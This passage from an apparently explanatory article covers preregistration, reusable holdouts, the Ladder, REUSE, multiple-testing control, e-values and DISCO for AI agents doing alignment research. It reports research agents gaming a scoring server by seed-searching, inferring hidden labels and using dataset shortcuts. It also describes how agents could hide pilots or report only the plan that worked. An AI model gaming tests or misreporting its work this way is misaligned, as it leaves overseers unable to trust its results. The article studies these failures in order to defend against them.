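Software can also check the experiment against the plan. In *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), a study of automated strategy search, tests confirm that each condition differs from its reference condition only in the way the plan declares. In the deception experiment, a check like this would catch an agent that gave the treated model a longer token limit than the baseline. Logs can help too, and Bronder's logs record which version of the code each run used and whether it contained unsaved changes. In one series, the main run began 18 seconds after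 Bronder saved the series' rules, and its code had no unsaved changes. A side experiment did have some, which the paper discloses.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, propose building registration into the research system, so that AI scientists send each hypothesis to a public, machine-readable repository before any simulation or laboratory test. An agent could do this with one automatic request, without the extra paperwork a human would face, so skipping it would have to be deliberate. The proposal concerns natural science, and nobody has tested it.

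None of these locks makes the plan a good one. In Otterson's experiment, a limit on output length cut off the wordier model's replies, and the first analysis found that adding a model from a second company caught far more planted bugs (*p* = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶). Neither the freeze nor any automatic check detected the problem. A review of the finished analysis found it, and after Otterson repaired the tool and repeated the affected runs, the effect was no longer significant. The same could happen in the deception experiment if the treated model gave longer explanations and the software cut off the end of its answers, where the lie was.

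### When the plan has to change

Teams will find mistakes after freezing the plan, and correcting them is legitimate. Confidence in the corrected result should depend largely on what the team had seen when it made the change. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting information, the researchers found a flaw in their scoring while a third test was already running. They wrote an amendment before reading any of that test's answers or scores, and they kept every original metric beside the new ones so that readers can see both results.

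*Knowing the Store* (2026), a paper on memory systems for agents, makes no confirmatory claim for some of its additions. Its authors registered these before running them, but already knew earlier results on the same items. An agent that reuses its exploration questions in the final test has also seen results on those items, so registering its plan before that test does not make the test confirmatory.

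Freezing the plan does not help if people see the results too soon. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) planned for no one to look at results until all 60 trained systems had finished. The software scored each system as it finished, so the researchers had seen outcomes before they corrected an error in one denominator and before they reached a verdict. They report that they changed nothing in response to the results, but say the planned protection was gone. The program that runs an agent's experiment should therefore hold back all scores until the last run ends.

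### Thousands of private pilots

An agent can fit thousands of models before it registers a plan. At the price Miao and colleagues paid, fitting 10,000 models would cost $168 and take one agent about 25 hours. The agent could then register the best one and truthfully report that it followed the plan.

The harm from running pilots before freezing the plan depends on what the agent used them to select. Testing on new questions and new training seeds removes any advantage that came from luck, so a method with no effect still passes a 5% test only 5% of the time, whether the agent ran 10 pilots or 10,000. But bias in the measure remains. More pilots make the agent more likely to find a judge prompt that misses the treated model's way of lying, and preregistration then gives that biased measure undeserved credibility.

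An agent could also register many plans and report only the one that worked. With 20 independent plans, the chance of at least one false success is 64%, the same as with 20 tests. Thomas and colleagues note that the preregistration site AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and that OSF, another registry, makes every plan public after a delay.

Human researchers have to remember their pilots and report them honestly. A team that runs an agent on its own machines can log every model call and training run where the agent can't edit the record. The team can then count the pilots itself and compare the agent's statement with the log. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* describes a record with some of this independence, in which software refused log entries from the project's own coordinating role.

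### Preregistering for the next model

Testing on new questions cannot reveal that a prompt exploits a quirk of one judge model. Thomas and colleagues propose testing on a new model instead. The researcher settles the procedure on current models and registers it, along with a rule for which future models qualify. The researcher then runs the registered analysis on the first qualifying model to be released. Because that model does not exist when the plan is registered, nobody can tune the prompt to it.

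They tested this on the peer reviews and food diaries with 20 models from four companies, using 11 configurations that differed in wording, format and sampling settings. A configuration counted as a hack if the model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. Of the 23 hacks on the reviews, 17 (73.9%) failed on the next model released, as did 32 of the 44 (72.7%) on the diaries.

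Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice, registering the experiment on March 25, 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven configurations had hacked the previous model, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%.

The overall percentages are less impressive when compared with the base rates. Of the 184 usable results on the food diaries, 44 were hacks, so a configuration chosen at random would have failed 76% of the time. A configuration that had just hacked one model failed on the next 73% of the time, almost as often. Most of these hacks were probably luck, since a fair coin gives at least 53 heads in 100 tosses about 31% of the time, and only two of the 44 reached the 59% that an ordinary significance test would require. The protocol is still useful here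 because it leaves the researcher no better off than someone who picks a configuration at random.

On the review task, only 12% of all results were hacks, but 26% of hacks carried over to the next model, so some configurations exploited a real weakness. For example, asking the model to classify ten reviews at once produced a hack on three releases in a row. Testing on the next model protects well against luck and quirks but less well against a weakness that several models share.

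Of the six models released after the registration, four could still be hacked by at least one of the 11 configurations. All four failed on the food diaries, and Grok 4.20 also failed on the reviews. A researcher who searches needs only one configuration to work, and with a bar as low as 53%, there is a good chance that at least one of 11 tries will succeed by luck alone. Waiting for a newer model would therefore achieve little if the researcher could search again on that model. Committing to one configuration before the model exists protects against this.

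Waiting to test on the next model has modest drawbacks. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study would have had a median wait of 10.3 days, and real effects were about as easy to detect on the next model as on the same one. When Thomas and colleagues simulated researchers who chose their configuration strategically, testing on the next model still stopped at least 60% of hacks. With models from only one company, it stopped at least 50%, though that figure is based on few cases.

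All this evidence comes from two yes-or-no labeling tasks with 100 items each. In the deception experiment, the judge is the natural part to replace. The team could register the judge's prompt and threshold, save the answers, and grade them with the next qualifying judge. The team would need to require the new judge to pass the same check against human labels, and use the following release if it fails. The model under test is harder to replace, because a team often needs to know whether one particular model has become less deceptive.

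### Objections to preregistration

Some researchers think preregistration is pointless when experiments are cheap. Horton (2023), quoted by Vaccaro, writes in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* that when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that preregistration has to provide the restraint that high costs once did. Medical researchers already register reviews of published studies, even though reanalyzing those studies costs almost nothing.

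A 2026 revision of Horton's paper, written with Filippas and Manning, calls this danger prompt hacking and recommends publishing the code and showing results under many variations of the prompt, including translations into another language and back. Public code lets a skeptic rerun everything for a few dollars. But Vaccaro points out that the code shows only the researcher's final choices, and that busy reviewers are unlikely to search for the alternatives. The low cost of rerunning is also a weaker argument in alignment work, where an experiment may involve training ten models. Researchers can combine prompt variations with preregistration by registering the list of variations before running them.

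A second objection is that researchers can fake a plan by exploring first and then registering what worked. Vaccaro concedes that a dishonest researcher can lie about pilots, but replies that a dated record makes lying riskier. That risk is to the researcher's reputation, which an agent may not care about, so logs outside the agent's control are a better safeguard.

Critics also say, correctly, that any single specification is arbitrary. A plan with one judge and one threshold supports a claim about only that judge and threshold. Registering several specifications and a rule for combining their results broadens the claim, though someone still has to choose the specifications. The specimen plan compromises by naming one primary threshold and also reporting results at two others.

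The worry that committing to a plan stifles discovery seems weaker, because a plan restricts only what a researcher can call confirmed. Bronder registered a prediction that the narrator's tone of voice would change the player's claims in a particular order, and the data contradicted it. Bronder also noticed, without having predicted it, that the player made strong claims more often when the game showed its remaining budget as a plain number (38%) than as a fading lantern (15%). The paper reports this as a hypothesis for a later test.

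Preregistration takes time and effort. *Reproducibility* (2025), which argues for requiring it in AI research, cites evidence that it can lengthen projects and add stress, although researchers recommend it overall. An agent can draft the plan in minutes, so most of the remaining burden is the time a person spends reading it.

### Who should choose the measure

If the agent will be judged by the measure, someone else should choose it. An agent rewarded for reducing deception has a reason to prefer a measure on which deception is easy to reduce, and it can find a respectable argument for that measure without intending to mislead. Bisht and colleagues observe that even in the best-known successes of AI in science, people specified the problem and defined what counted as success.

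The agent can still help the team choose measures, because it probably knows more benchmarks than the team does and can point out faults, such as a judge that confuses politeness with honesty. The team can ask it for a list of candidate measures and their known faults before it trains any model with the new method. If the agent makes the list after exploratory runs, it may leave out the measures on which the method did badly.

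A second agent could make the choice if no person has time, provided its score does not depend on the result and it has not seen the first agent's pilots. It may share the first agent's blind spots, particularly if both run on the same model. A person should at least read about 50 graded answers before approving the measure, since that takes an hour and could catch a judge that records "I do not halt yet" as a halt.

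## Limiting what the agent learns from the test data

A research agent can learn about the test from its scores even when someone else has chosen the metric and frozen it. Every score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test set. If the agent keeps the changes that raised its score and drops those that lowered it, it gradually fits its method to those questions without having to see them, much as if it had trained on them.

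Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate the problem with an attack on machine-learning competition leaderboards. Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions and an entrant submits 150 sets of random answers. The entrant keeps the sets that scored above 50% and submits the majority vote among them. Each of these sets matches slightly more than half of the hidden answers, and the vote combines these small advantages. It should score about 62% on the test, though it would still be right only half the time on new questions. The best single set would score only about 56%, so using the scores to build a new submission inflates the result about twice as much as picking the best set. With *k* submissions and *n* questions, the attack's inflation grows with √(*k*/*n*), while the inflation from picking the best of *k* grows only with √(log *k*/*n*).

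### Nine agents with unlimited submissions

Wen and colleagues saw this kind of leakage in alignment research. Their problem was to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The weak teacher was a chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was a base model with 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chat answers people prefer.

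People set the metric, performance gap recovered (PGR), before the agents started. PGR is a fraction that is 0 if the student only matches its weak teacher and 1 if it matches a strong model trained on the true labels.

Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. Each agent had its own sandbox and a vague suggestion of where to start, and the agents shared their findings and code. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, agents without separate starting points soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR almost three times the humans' best.

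The sandboxes contained no labels. An agent could send its predictions to a remote server as often as it liked, and the server returned a PGR score each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially made their test set a validation set. The 0.97 was therefore measured on questions for which the agents had already received feedback during up to 800 hours of work.

In one extreme case, an agent exploited that feedback by training models with many random seeds, using the best-scoring one to train the next generation of models, and repeating the process. Agents also worked out some of the hidden labels by comparing the scores of different submissions, and concentrated on the few questions they were least sure about.

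Other tricks relied on the datasets. In the maths task, where the model had to judge whether an answer was correct, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the weak teacher. In the coding task, an agent grouped the solutions by which language model had probably written them and found which groups were correct more often. Some agents wrote tests and ran the code.

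Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others. According to Anthropic, the team detected and disqualified the hacked entries. Such entries are easy enough to catch when a method runs code it was supposed to judge. It is harder to catch a mediocre method that had a lucky seed, because its results look much like those of a good one.

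Capping submissions helped only when the cap was very strict, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under any practical cap, the agents rationed their submissions and the same hacks appeared. Some of these hacks hardly depend on scores. Choosing the most common answer, for example, also works on new questions from the same source, and Wen and colleagues found that it worked on their harder maths and coding questions too. They therefore ran the main search on the chat data, which was harder to hack, and kept the other two datasets for checking the results.

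The two best methods from the chat task had mixed results on new datasets, where the team allowed changes to their settings but not to the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still about double the human baseline. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on coding. This method relied on the strong model's own untrained predictions, which were much weaker for code. These results make it unlikely that the 0.97 was mostly luck, since a lucky fit to chat questions would not help with maths. They also suggest that 0.97 is a poor estimate of what the method would achieve on other tasks.

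The team also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, corrects the labels and retrains the student. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. In the full study, this method is one of the best, with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, though Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of getting predictions from the production model was too crude, so this one trial is weak evidence against the agents' methods in general.

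### The reusable holdout

Instead of rationing submissions, a team can change what each answer gives away. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a program called Thresholdout that stands between the analyst and the hidden data, or holdout. The analyst has full access to a separate training set. For each model the analyst submits, the program does the following:

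1. It computes the model's average score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. It compares the difference between them with a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training score. The analyst could have computed that alone, and learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout score with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget, *B*.
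5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

An analyst whose models do equally well on the training and holdout sets can keep querying the holdout without using up the budget. The cut-off includes noise because an exact one would let the analyst find the holdout score by submitting slightly different models until the answer changed.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance τ of the true value as long as fewer than *B* of the submitted models have clearly overfitted the training data. This holds even if the analyst bases each model on all the earlier answers. For *m* submissions, the holdout size needed grows with log(*m*)/τ², multiplied by a factor that depends on *B*. If τ and *B* are fixed, doubling the holdout roughly squares the number of submissions the guarantee covers. Halving τ for the same *m* and *B* takes about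 four times as much holdout data.

One test of Thresholdout used pure noise, with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 variables unrelated to the labels. The simulated analyst kept variables correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined the best 500 into a classifier. An ordinary holdout gave this classifier an accuracy of over 63%, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting. In another test, 20 of the variables were slightly informative, and the analyst still found a good classifier when using Thresholdout.

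The formal guarantee is much less practical than the experiment. With the constants in Dwork and colleagues' theorem, 150 submissions, a budget of 10 and a tolerance of 5 points at 95% confidence would require a holdout of about 58 million examples. Using new questions for every submission would require only about 261,000 in total. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the theorem's constants for direct use. They chose looser settings for their experiment, which worked but were not covered by a proof.

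Alignment benchmarks are also too small for the method to work well. In the deception experiment, the agent might have 200 exploration questions and the program 500 hidden ones. If a model's true score is near 50%, the difference between its two measured scores has a standard error of about 4.2 points. Even without overfitting, the difference would exceed a 4-point threshold about a third of the time, so the budget would soon run out. If the hidden questions were harder, nearly every model could exceed the threshold.

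### The Ladder

Competition organisers mostly need to know how good the best entry so far is, which is easier than scoring every entry accurately. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder, a scoring program, for this easier task. It compares each new submission with the best previous one. If the new score is better by more than a fixed margin, the program publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the entrant cannot tell whether the submission was slightly better, slightly worse or much worse.

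The guarantee depends on how many different sequences of answers an entrant could see. With a margin of 5 points, the score can improve at most about 20 times between 0% and 100%, so the whole sequence amounts to a list of when the score improved and what each new score was. Far fewer of these lists are possible than sequences of exact scores, and a large enough test set can give accurate results for all of them at once.

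With the Ladder, the error of the published best score for *k* submissions and *n* questions is at most on the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), even if the entrant is deliberately trying to overfit. No method can do better than about √(log *k*/*n*), so there may be room to improve on Blum and Hardt's result. For a fixed error, doubling the test set roughly squares the number of submissions that are guaranteed to be safe under the Ladder, whereas it only doubles the number needed to cause that error through the voting attack on a leaderboard that publishes exact scores.

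The right margin is hard to know in advance, so a second version of the Ladder sets it automatically. It compares the new model with the current best question by question and publishes the new score if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. This test is weak because about 15% of models no better than the current best would pass. Blum and Hardt describe it as a heuristic.

They simulated the voting attack on a test with 4,000 leaderboard questions. The bias grew rapidly with the number of submissions when the leaderboard gave nearly exact scores, but remained small under the Ladder. They then used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, and the rankings barely changed. Entrants had overfitted very little there, so the replay shows only that the Ladder would have done little harm. The evidence that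 it prevents overfitting comes from the simulated attack and the proof.

As with the reusable holdout, the worst-case guarantee is loose for tests of ordinary size. With 150 submissions and 5,000 questions, Blum and Hardt's argument bounds the error at about 20 points with 95% confidence, which is much looser than an alignment team would want.

### Counting every path a search could take

The best score can be accurate even if some of the changes that led to it were not improvements. In their forest-type experiment, Sun and colleagues found that the search kept many changes that did not help. They attribute such mistakes to picking the best of several candidates in a round, testing in many rounds, and basing new candidates on earlier results from the same test set. Standard corrections for multiple tests cover the first two causes but assume that the candidates' design doesn't depend on the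 test results.

Their remedy, REUSE, returns only one piece of information per round, which is the candidate it accepted, if any. A round works like this:

1. The agent proposes up to eight candidates, using its own development data and the earlier decisions.
2. REUSE runs each candidate and the current program on the same test items and counts the items where only one of them succeeds.
3. It calculates how likely a fair coin would be to favour the candidate at least that strongly.
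4. If that probability is below a strict limit for any candidate, REUSE accepts the passing candidate with the largest gain.
5. It keeps a lower bound on the total improvement in a log that the agent cannot see.

The limit has to account for every history of decisions the agent could have seen. Suppose REUSE has accepted three changes in 99 rounds. There are 156,849 ways to choose the three rounds and 512 ways to choose the winning candidates, which makes about 80 million possible histories. Once the history is fixed, the agent's next candidates do not depend on the test set, so an ordinary significance test is valid. REUSE divides a total error rate of 5% among all the histories, rounds and candidates, so with 95% probability, every change it accepts during the search is a real improvement on the type of task the test items came from.

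This makes small improvements hard to detect. If the candidate and the current program disagree on 10% of 2,000 test items, the candidate needs a true gain of roughly 2.7 points to pass in the first round. In round 100, after three accepted changes, it needs about 6 points. Sun and colleagues reduced the required gain by first screening candidates on 20,000 development examples. They then sent a single promising candidate to the test set about four times per run. By the fourth such test, after two accepted changes, a gain of about 3.2 points is enough.

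They compared REUSE with seven other rules for accepting changes, using 30 runs of 200 rounds for each rule and test size. A change counted as unhelpful if it did not improve the score on 50,000 other examples. The table shows four of the rules.

| Rule for accepting a change | Accepted, 2,000 items | Unhelpful | Final gain | Accepted, 10,000 items | Unhelpful | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
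| Largest positive gain | 390 | 75 | 7.04 points | 426 | 71 | 7.19 points |
| Significant at 5% each time | 193 | 4 | 6.45 | 243 | 3 | 7.23 |
| 5% divided equally among 1,600 comparisons | 38 | 0 | 2.35 | 194 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 | 177 | 0 | 7.19 |

The worst rule picked its starting point from the four highest-scoring programs so far. With the smaller test set, 89 of its 429 accepted changes (20.7%) were unhelpful. REUSE accepted no unhelpful changes, and its final program was about as good as the best of the others.

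The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of REUSE's statistical test, because REUSE also screened candidates on the development data and the other rules did not. When REUSE tested a candidate in every round, it again accepted no unhelpful changes, but with 2,000 items it accepted only one change per run on average. Much of its progress in the main experiment therefore probably came from the screening.

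Sun and colleagues also checked whether screening alone would have been enough. They made the screening much weaker and ran ten searches with the test and ten without it. The test rejected all nine unhelpful candidates that reached it. The searches without the test accepted six unhelpful changes, but their final programs were not significantly worse than those from the searches with it.

An ordinary 5% test also removed nearly all the unhelpful changes, and dividing the 5% equally removed all of them, even though neither rule accounts for candidates based on earlier results. So the experiment gives little evidence that this third source of error was large. It might be larger with a stronger model that looked for weaknesses in the test.

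The log of lower bounds may be the most useful part for someone judging a result. When REUSE compared the final program directly with the original, it could guarantee an average gain of 3.1 points with 2,000 items and 5.3 points with 10,000. The actual gain was about 7 points both times. A team that reports only what it can guarantee may therefore have to report less than half of the gain it measured, as it would here with 2,000 items.

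The experiment used a general machine-learning task, and many alignment benchmarks are much smaller. With 200 questions and two models that disagree on 30% of them, a single screened candidate would need a true gain of about 12 points to pass the first test, and about 18 points to pass the fourth test if two changes had already been accepted. Such tests could still confirm a method that removes most deception, but they would miss a series of modest improvements.

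### Agents can work with very little feedback

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested whether research agents running on Claude Opus need full scores to make progress. The tasks used eight general machine learning datasets, including one on predicting which chat answers people prefer. Some agents saw a full score after each submission, while others got one bit of feedback, which was whether the new model beat their previous best. On all eight datasets, the agents with one-bit feedback did as well or slightly better on data that neither group had used.

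The one-bit agents could make at most 50 submissions and receive at most seven reports of an improvement. Because the first submission always counts as an improvement, seven improvements can fall among the 50 submissions in only about 14 million ways. For a test of 5,000 items, the basic formula gives a 95% margin of error of 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 points for the seventh. A tighter formula for right-or-wrong answers gave margins of about 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification datasets, which had between 5,000 and 50,000 validation items.

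Bertran and colleagues found no overfitting even among the agents that saw full scores, some of which ran for several hundred rounds. This is consistent with earlier research. When researchers built new versions of two famous image tests, improvements on the old tests mostly carried over to the new ones, and a review of over a hundred Kaggle competitions found little serious overfitting.

Wen and colleagues' agents had more opportunity to exploit their test than the agents in the one-bit study. They submitted lists of answers, which they could change one question at a time, and nine of them pooled their findings over 800 hours. The agents in the one-bit study trained models under a neutral instruction to try a range of approaches and use the metric to choose among them.

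Bertran and colleagues found overfitting when they gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unused data. Some agents had trained directly on the validation examples.

A team can also limit how much information leaves the search. Bertran and colleagues had a model summarise each successful method in at most 32 tokens, and a fresh agent with only that summary and the training data tried to reproduce it. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original result or beat it at 38 of 41 checkpoints. They also tested the agents told to maximise the score, using summaries of up to 128 tokens. All 38 overfitted results failed to reproduce, as did six of the other 64. A short summary can describe a sound method, but it has no room for the details of thousands of validation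 examples. A shortcut such as choosing the most common answer would fit in the summary, so this check would not catch it.

### What each safeguard costs

A submission budget is the easiest safeguard to set up, but the agent can check fewer ideas against hidden data and has to rely more on its own development questions. Limiting only the number of submissions is inefficient. Ten exact scores on a 500-question test allow about 10²⁷ possible sequences of feedback, compared with 14 million for 50 yes-or-no answers about whether the score improved, if at most seven are yes. It is better to limit the number of reported improvements and allow more submissions.

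Coarse feedback withholds information that the agent could use to diagnose failures. One bit cannot show that a method reduced a model's lies about facts but not its lies about its own actions, so the agent also needs development questions that it can examine freely. Returning nothing new unless there is a clear improvement protects the test data, and rounding the scores is not a good substitute. Blum and Hardt prove that their voting attack still works when a leaderboard rounds scores to the nearest 1/√*n*, which is about 4.5 percentage points for 500 questions.

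Coarse feedback alone is also not enough when the test is small. With 500 hidden questions, the basic formula for one-bit feedback gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points by the seventh improvement. If the team saves those questions for a single final test, the ordinary 95% margin for a score near 50% is 4.4 points.

A one-shot final test gives the cleanest estimate, but it sets aside questions that could have guided the search. It also works only once, because if the model fails and the team sends the agent back to improve it, the result becomes feedback and the next test needs new questions. Testing five finalists and reporting the best score brings back the inflation that comes from picking a winner. The agent should submit a trained model instead of a list of answers, as in the later study by Chen and colleagues, because this makes individual labels harder to work out.

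New datasets take the most work, because someone has to write or find the questions, label them and check that the judge works on them. But only new datasets can catch a shortcut, since the other options draw their hidden questions from the same source as the rest. A lower score on a new dataset can have more than one explanation. The fall from 0.97 on chat to 0.47 on coding could mean that the agents had overfitted the chat data, or that the method depends on abilities the student lacks in coding. Wen and colleagues recommend using several datasets during the search and new ones afterwards, which should make a method that depends on one dataset less likely to win. The team should also decide beforehand whether the agent may adjust its method's settings for the new dataset, because if the agent sees a score after each adjustment, that dataset becomes another source of feedback.

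## Controlling false findings across many tests

Even a well-guarded test set gives false findings if an agent runs enough tests on it. Suppose the team widens the deception experiment. The research agent must now find out which of many training methods reduce deception, and whether any of them cause other misbehaviour, such as flattery or hiding mistakes. It uses each result to choose the next test, so nobody knows beforehand whether it will run 50 tests or 500.

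### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

The problem is easiest when the search has ended. Suppose the agent has compared ten training methods with neutral training. The table shows the six smallest *p*-values, and the other four are 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90.

| Rank | *p*-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
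| 3 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.030 |

All six would pass an uncorrected 5% test. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a method passes only if its *p*-value is 0.005 or less, and only two do. This keeps the chance of one or more false findings, known as the familywise error rate, at 5% or below, whether or not the tests are independent.

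Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings reported. It compares the *k*-th smallest *p*-value with *k* × 0.05/10 and finds the largest *p*-value within its limit. That *p*-value and all smaller ones pass. Here it is the fifth, so the first five methods pass, including the third, even though its *p*-value of 0.016 is above its own limit of 0.015. If none of the ten methods worked, a cut-off of 0.025 would let through 0.25 false findings on average, which is 5% of five. The procedure's guarantee requires tests that are independent or related in certain ways, while Bonferroni's does not.

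A team about to train its main model with one of these methods would probably want the Bonferroni correction, since a single false finding could be expensive. A team that only wants a list of suspected misbehaviours for people to check can tolerate some false leads.

### When the search has no fixed end

Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg don't suit an agent that keeps thinking of new tests. Bonferroni requires the total number of tests, as *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) points out, and Benjamini–Hochberg can't be applied until all the *p*-values are available. *SCORE* (2026) describes the online version of the problem, in which the analyst must decide on each hypothesis immediately, without knowing which others will follow or how many.

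Online methods divide the 5% among the tests as they are run. The simplest gives test number *i* a fixed share, such as 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), and these shares never add up to more than 1, however many tests are run. The p-value threshold is 0.025 for the first test, 0.00045 for the tenth and 0.000005 for the hundredth. If each measured drop in deception has a standard error of 2.24 points, as in the earlier example with 500 questions, the first method needs a drop of 5.0 points to pass, the tenth 7.9 and the hundredth 10.2, so a good method is more likely to be missed if it is tested late.

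Methods that control the false discovery rate can be less strict, because each finding raises the number of false ones that the same percentage allows. They therefore restore part of the error allowance after every discovery. In Sargsyan's illustration of one such method, LORD, the first threshold is 0.00027, and a discovery there raises the second to 0.00247. The second *p*-value, 0.048, would have been significant in an ordinary test but misses this threshold. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses SAFFRON, a related method that also uses the number of large *p*-values to estimate how many tests had no effect to find. Its task, finding unplanned effects of changing a model, is close to the agent's task here.

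An error budget across tests does not correct for repeated looks at a single test. An agent might ask 50 questions, check the *p*-value, ask ten more and check again. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an agent that can continue forever and stop as soon as the *p*-value falls below 0.05 is certain to get a false finding eventually. E-values solve this problem because they remain valid whenever the agent chooses to stop.

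### An e-value for deception

An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if there is no effect. It is like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at fair odds that the effect is real. If there is no effect, the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. Otherwise, someone who always quit at $20 would make a profit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. An agent can therefore check an e-value after every answer, stop when it reaches 20, and still have a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

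In the deception experiment, the base model and the treated model answer the same questions. On each question, the gambler bets 40% of the current money that the base model is the only one that lies. The money is multiplied by 1.4 if only the base model lies and by 0.6 if only the treated model lies, and it stays the same if both lie or both are honest. If the training method does nothing, then when only one model lies, it is equally likely to be either one.

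Suppose that in a set of 100 questions, both models lie on 24, only the base model lies on 16, and only the treated model lies on 4. Deception has fallen from 40% to 28%, and the e-value is 1.4¹⁶ × 0.6⁴ = 28.2, which is enough. If the split had been 14 to 6, the e-value would have been 5.2, and the agent could have asked more questions and kept multiplying. If only the base model had lied on each of the first nine questions where the two differed, the e-value would have reached 20.7 and the agent could have stopped there.

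This freedom to stop at any time makes the test less sensitive. An ordinary one-sided test of the 16-to-4 split gives *p* = 0.006, which is much stronger evidence than an e-value of 28. The result also depends on the stake, which the agent has to fix before seeing the answers. A 10% stake would have given an e-value of 3.0, and a 60% stake 47.2. *Evidence-Gated Research* (Guo, 2026) avoids guessing the stake by dividing the initial dollar among eight stakes between 3% and 82%. That would give an e-value of 15.5 here, which is not quite enough.

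An agent needs both e-values and a budget shared across all its candidates. *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (2026) reports 3,000 simulated research programmes in finance. In each one, an agent chose about ten promising candidates from data with no real effect. At least one false finding occurred in 93% of programmes when the agent repeatedly checked ordinary *p*-values, in 18% when each candidate had a separate e-value threshold of 20, and in 1.8% when all the candidates shared one budget.

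### Searching for unknown behaviours

The most relevant work for alignment audits is *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, which studies agents that look for patterns in another model's behavior. The paper distinguishes patterns from striking examples. A transcript in which a model lies to a doctor is an example, while "the model lies to doctors more than 20% of the time" is a claim about a pattern, which an agent can test on new prompts.

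They first measured how often existing search methods report patterns that are not there. The false discovery rate, averaged over their tasks, ranged from about 40% to 95% depending on the method. Asking the target model to describe its own behaviour was among the worst methods. For example, one image model reported that it had trouble completing symmetrical drawings of complex patterns, but it succeeded in 99 of 100 trials.

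Their own method, DISCO, works in rounds:

1. A language model picks a hypothesis, either a new one or one that it has already tested.
2. For a new hypothesis, an agent fixes the statistical test before anyone writes a prompt.
3. A separate model call writes fresh prompts, without seeing any earlier answers.
4. The target model answers, and the test gives a *p*-value.
5. DISCO converts it to an e-value with the formula κ*p*^(κ−1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen beforehand, and multiplies the result into the hypothesis's running total. With κ = 0.5, a *p*-value of 0.01 becomes 5 and one of 0.5 becomes 0.71.
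6. Testing of a hypothesis ends when its total reaches 50, falls below 0.99 or has been through three rounds.

When the query budget runs out, DISCO applies eBH, a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values that works however the hypotheses are related. If the agent tested *K* hypotheses, it can report the top *k* if each has an e-value of at least *K*/(*k*α), where α is the target false discovery rate. With a target of 10% and 12 hypotheses, the agent can report five findings if each has an e-value of at least 24.

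Ordinary eBH requires *K*, the number of hypotheses, in advance. In the text tasks the agent had 30 rounds, so it would have had to plan for 30 hypotheses. If it then tested only 12, those five findings would need e-values of 60. If *K* were instead the number actually tested, an agent could stop proposing hypotheses just when a false one had strong evidence by chance, which would lower the e-value that hypothesis needed. DISCO prevents this by hiding the evidence from the model that picks hypotheses. That model receives only the number of times it has tested each one and whether the total is below 0.99, above 50 or in between. DISCO then corrects for the remaining influence by simulating 100,000 runs of a hypothesis with no real effect.

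The guarantee assumes that each test is valid and that the target's answers do not depend on earlier prompts. In the version used for the experiments, it also applies only if no false hypothesis reached the ceiling of 50. Madras and colleagues put the probability of meeting this condition at about 97% on average, so with a target rate of 10%, the unconditional guarantee is closer to 13%.

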